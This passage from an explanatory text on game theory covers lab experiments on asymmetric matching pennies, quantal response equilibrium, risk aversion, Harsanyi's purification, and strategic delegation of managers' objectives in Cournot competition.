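| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

The Column players came fairly close to the equilibrium, but the Row players followed their own payoffs. When X was 320 and 16% of Column players chose Left, Top was worth about 85 cents to Row on average and Bottom about 74, so choosing Top was not a mistake. The Column players who chose Left made the costly error, because nearly every Row player chose Top, which made Left worth about 42 cents and Right 78.

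People might learn to play the equilibrium with practice. Jack Ochs tested this in experiments published in 1995, which Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) describe in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*. Row earned X at Top-Left, 1 at Bottom-Right and nothing otherwise, while Column earned 1 at the other two outcomes. Ochs set X at 1, 4 or 9. Sixteen people played each version for 56 to 64 rounds, keeping the same role throughout and facing a randomly chosen opponent each round.

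In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time whatever X is, but the Row players chose Top more often when X was higher. With X = 4, they chose it in 57% of the first 48 rounds. Column players chose Left in 35% of those rounds, compared with 20% in equilibrium.

McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber ran similar games in 2000. Row players chose Top about 64% of the time when the larger prize was nine times the smaller, and 55% when it was four times the smaller. The second figure comes from only two sessions, in which they chose Top 46% and 64% of the time.

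### Quantal response equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) proposed an explanation in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. They assume that players choose better options more often but not always, and expect others to do the same. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player responds in this noisy way to the actual probabilities of the other players' choices. In the usual version, every player is a softmax agent.

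When X is 320, such a Row player can't mix evenly. If she did, Left and Right would be equally good for Column, who would also mix evenly. But then Top would be much better than Bottom, and Row would choose it more often. In equilibrium, Row chooses Top more often than Bottom, and Column chooses Right more often than Left, but not often enough to make Row indifferent.

| Temperature (cents) | Top | Left |
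|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 62% | 13% |
| 20 | 82% | 22% |
| 35 | 85% | 31% |

As the temperature falls to zero, the players approach the Nash equilibrium. At very high temperatures, both choose almost at random. If both players have the same temperature, Row never chooses Top much more than 85% of the time, so the model can't match the 96% that Goeree and Holt observed. Matching it would require a temperature of about 3.5 for Row and 22 for Column. An equilibrium model may also be unsuitable for a game that people play only once, since they have no chance to learn how others behave.

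The direction of the effect doesn't depend on the softmax formula. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) assumes only that every option has some chance of being chosen, that these chances change smoothly with expected payoffs, that an option becomes more likely when its own payoff rises, and that better options are more likely than worse ones. Suppose X rises and Row doesn't choose Top more often. Column's payoffs haven't changed, so Column must play Left at least as often as before. But then Top has become more valuable to Row, so Row must choose it more often, which is a contradiction.

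These assumptions also make the theory testable. With X = 320, they require Row to choose Top at least half the time and Column to choose Left between 1/8 and 1/2 of the time. Only 3/16 of all possible combinations meet both conditions, and the observed frequencies, 96% Top and 16% Left, are among them.

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2006) prove in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that the theory can fit anything without such restrictions. Suppose one option is worth 1 and another 2, and the player sees the first option's value with a random error. If the error is +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, it averages zero, but the player picks the worse option 90% of the time.

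*Doing statistical game theory* (Turocy, 2016) repeats McKelvey and Palfrey's fit of the softmax version to Ochs's data for X = 4, with a separate temperature for each block of rounds.

| Rounds | Top: observed | Top: fitted | Left: observed | Left: fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 53% | 62% | 37% | 38% |
| 17–32 | 57% | 61% | 39% | 41% |
| 33–48 | 61% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| 49–52 | 46% | 50% | 29% | 20% |

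In the last block, the best-fitting temperature is practically zero, which corresponds to the Nash equilibrium. This is weak evidence that the players had learned to play the equilibrium, because the block has only four rounds and, by a second estimation method, play was closest to completely random.

In the first two blocks, the model predicts a larger effect of Row's payoffs than Ochs observed. Over the first 48 rounds, Top earned Row more than twice as much as Bottom on average, so it is surprising that Row players didn't choose Top more often.

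Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) attribute this to risk aversion. They estimate a constant relative risk aversion of 0.42 from Ochs's data and 0.43 from the later experiments by McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber. At 0.43, a prize nine times as large is worth only about 3.5 times as much to the player, and one four times as large about 2.2 times. Even without noise, this raises the equilibrium chance of Left from 10% to 22% with the ninefold prize and from 20% to 31% with the fourfold prize. The later experiments found 23% and 32.5%. But with risk aversion alone, Row would still mix evenly, so noise is needed to explain why Row favours Top.

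However, Ochs paid people in lottery tickets for a fixed prize. Expected utility is linear in the chance of winning that prize, so risk aversion shouldn't have affected their choices. Goeree and colleagues conclude that this method of removing risk aversion didn't work. The estimate may instead reflect some other reason for undervaluing the larger payoff.

They also ran a more direct test, in which each player chose between a safe option paying 200 or 160 cents and a risky one paying 370 or 10. They prove that if players are risk-neutral, Column chooses the risky option at least half the time in every quantal response equilibrium that meets the 2005 paper's conditions. Column players chose it 35% of the time overall, and less than half the time in each of the six sessions. The same players' choices between simple lotteries gave a risk aversion of 0.31, a little below the 0.44 estimated from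 the game.

A change of payoffs can also greatly change behaviour without moving the Nash equilibrium. In the traveller's dilemma, which Goeree and Holt also tested, two players each claim a whole number from 180 to 300. Both receive the lower claim in cents, and the player with the higher claim pays R cents to the other. If R is greater than 1, a player always gains by undercutting the other by one, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 180. Nearly 80% of players did so when R was 180, but about the same share claimed 300 when R was 5.

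R determines how much a mistake costs. Against a claim of 300, claiming 299 instead of 300 earns an extra 179 cents if R is 180, but only 4 if R is 5. With R = 5, players who respond noisily to such small differences often make high claims, which gives others a reason to claim more too. High claims can persist when the game is repeated. In an earlier experiment with claims from 80 to 200 and R = 5, the average claim rose from about 180 in the first round to 196 in the fifth.

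### Harsanyi's purification

In a mixed equilibrium, Row is indifferent between Top and Bottom, so she has no reason to choose each exactly half the time. The economist John Harsanyi gave an answer to this problem in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs* (1973). The payoffs in a table leave out small influences known only to the player, such as a passing preference for Left, and these can settle that player's choice.

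Take the game with X = 320 again. Suppose Row gets a private bonus for choosing Top and Column gets one for choosing Left. Each bonus is equally likely to be anywhere from −d to d cents, and a negative bonus is a cost. Each player chooses the option that is better after counting her own bonus. When both probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, they satisfy

q = 1/2 + (320p − 40)/(2d) and p = 1/2 + (40 − 80q)/(2d).

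| Largest bonus d | Column plays Left if her bonus is above | Chance of Left | Chance of Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 7.4 cents | 13.1% | 59.2% |
| 1 cent | 0.75 cents | 12.5% | 50.9% |

Every player has a single best choice, so nobody randomizes, except possibly when a player's bonus falls exactly on the cutoff, which has probability zero. But Row doesn't know Column's bonus, so from her point of view Column plays Left about one time in eight. As the bonuses shrink, the probabilities approach those of the original mixed equilibrium. According to Game Theory 101's *The Purification Theorem*, the same is true of almost all mixed equilibria.

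Quantal response equilibrium uses the same kind of private disturbances but doesn't shrink them to zero. In this example, raising X from 80 to 320 increases the chance of Top by 9 percentage points when the bonuses are at most 10 cents, but by only 1 point when they are at most 1 cent. Purification explains how a population can produce a mixture without anyone randomising, but tiny disturbances can't explain the strong effects of Row's own payoffs in the experiments.

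### Equilibria that vanish

A small change in payoffs can also destroy an equilibrium. Suppose two people can each join a project or stay out. If both join, each gets 1, and otherwise both get 0. Both staying out is an equilibrium, because neither gains by joining alone. If each person also gets a bonus of 0.001 for joining, then joining is better whatever the other person does, so the only equilibrium is for both to join. If both stayed out before, each person's utility rises from 0 to 1.001.

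An agent choosing alone could gain at most 0.001 from such a bonus. Here, the rest of the gain comes from the other person's decision to join.

Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players can randomise, so changing the payoffs can't remove every equilibrium. The set of equilibria is upper hemicontinuous, like the optimal set of a single agent, so a small enough change can't create an equilibrium far from all the existing ones. If no payoff changes by more than e, an equilibrium survives whenever each player's strategy was better than any alternative by more than 2e, given what the others do. Even when an equilibrium doesn't survive, no player can gain more than 2e by being the only one to change strategy.

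Harsanyi proves in *Oddness of the Number of Equilibrium Points* that all finite games, except for a set of measure zero, have a finite, odd number of equilibria. In almost all games, a small enough change of payoffs also shifts each equilibrium only slightly. The project without the bonus has two equilibria, an even number, so it is one of the exceptions.

Games with several moves are often exceptions too if we list their complete strategies in a table, because strategies that differ only in situations that never arise always tie. *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* (Bhaskar and Stinchcombe, 2024) uses Harsanyi's approach to study what a player should infer on reaching a situation that would not occur in equilibrium. It adds an independent random shock to each player's payoff at every possible end of the game.

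### When a different utility function pays

An agent can sometimes do better on its own utility function by maximising a different one, but only in a game, because there the other players react. John Vickers showed this for firms in 1985, and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd developed the idea in 1987. An owner who cares only about profit may earn more by hiring a manager who also cares about sales.

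Suppose two firms sell the same product. Each chooses how much to produce, at a cost of $10 a unit, and the price in dollars is 130 minus their total output. Economists call this Cournot competition. If firm 2 makes q₂ units, firm 1's profit from making q₁ units is (120 − q₁ − q₂)q₁, which is highest when q₁ = (120 − q₂)/2. Firm 2's best response has the same form, so in equilibrium each makes 40 units and earns $1,600.

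Now suppose firm 1's owner promises the manager credit for an extra $30 on every unit sold, on top of profit. This costs the owner nothing because it only changes what the manager tries to maximise. The manager's best response becomes q₁ = (150 − q₂)/2. If firm 2 knows about the promise, then in the new equilibrium firm 1 makes 60 units and firm 2 makes 30.

| Credit per unit | Output of firms 1 and 2 | Price | Profit of firms 1 and 2 |
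|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 and 40 | $50 | $1,600 and $1,600 |
| $30 at firm 1 only | 60 and 30 | $40 | $1,800 and $900 |
| $24 at both | 48 and 48 | $34 | $1,152 and $1,152 |

Firm 1 earns $200 more, although its manager isn't maximising profit. With firm 2 making 30 units, firm 1 would earn the most, $2,025, by making 45. But firm 2 makes only 30 because it expects firm 1 to make 60.

Even a small distortion helps firm 1 if firm 2 reacts to it. With a credit of $1 a unit, firm 1 then gains about $13. It loses only $0.25 if firm 2 doesn't react, because its profit is nearly flat around the best output.

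Firm 2's owner has the same incentive. If both owners choose credits to maximise their own profits, each chooses $24, and both firms earn less than they would with managers who cared only about profit. Neither owner can gain by dropping the credit while the other keeps it.

The best distortion depends on how the rival reacts. In Cournot competition, a rival that expects higher output cuts its own, so an owner gains from having an aggressive manager. If the firms set prices for similar but not identical products, a rival that expects a higher price usually raises its own. Fershtman and Judd found that owners then want managers who care less about sales, and both firms can benefit.

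This works only if the rival knows the manager's objective. If firm 2 can't observe the $30 credit and expects firm 1 to make 40 units, it will also make 40. Firm 1's manager will then make 55, and firm 1's profit will fall from $1,600 to $1,375. The rival must also believe that the objective will last. Once firm 2 has committed to making 30 units, firm 1's owner would gain $225 by secretly telling the manager to maximise profit instead. If firm 2 expects this, it won't cut its output.
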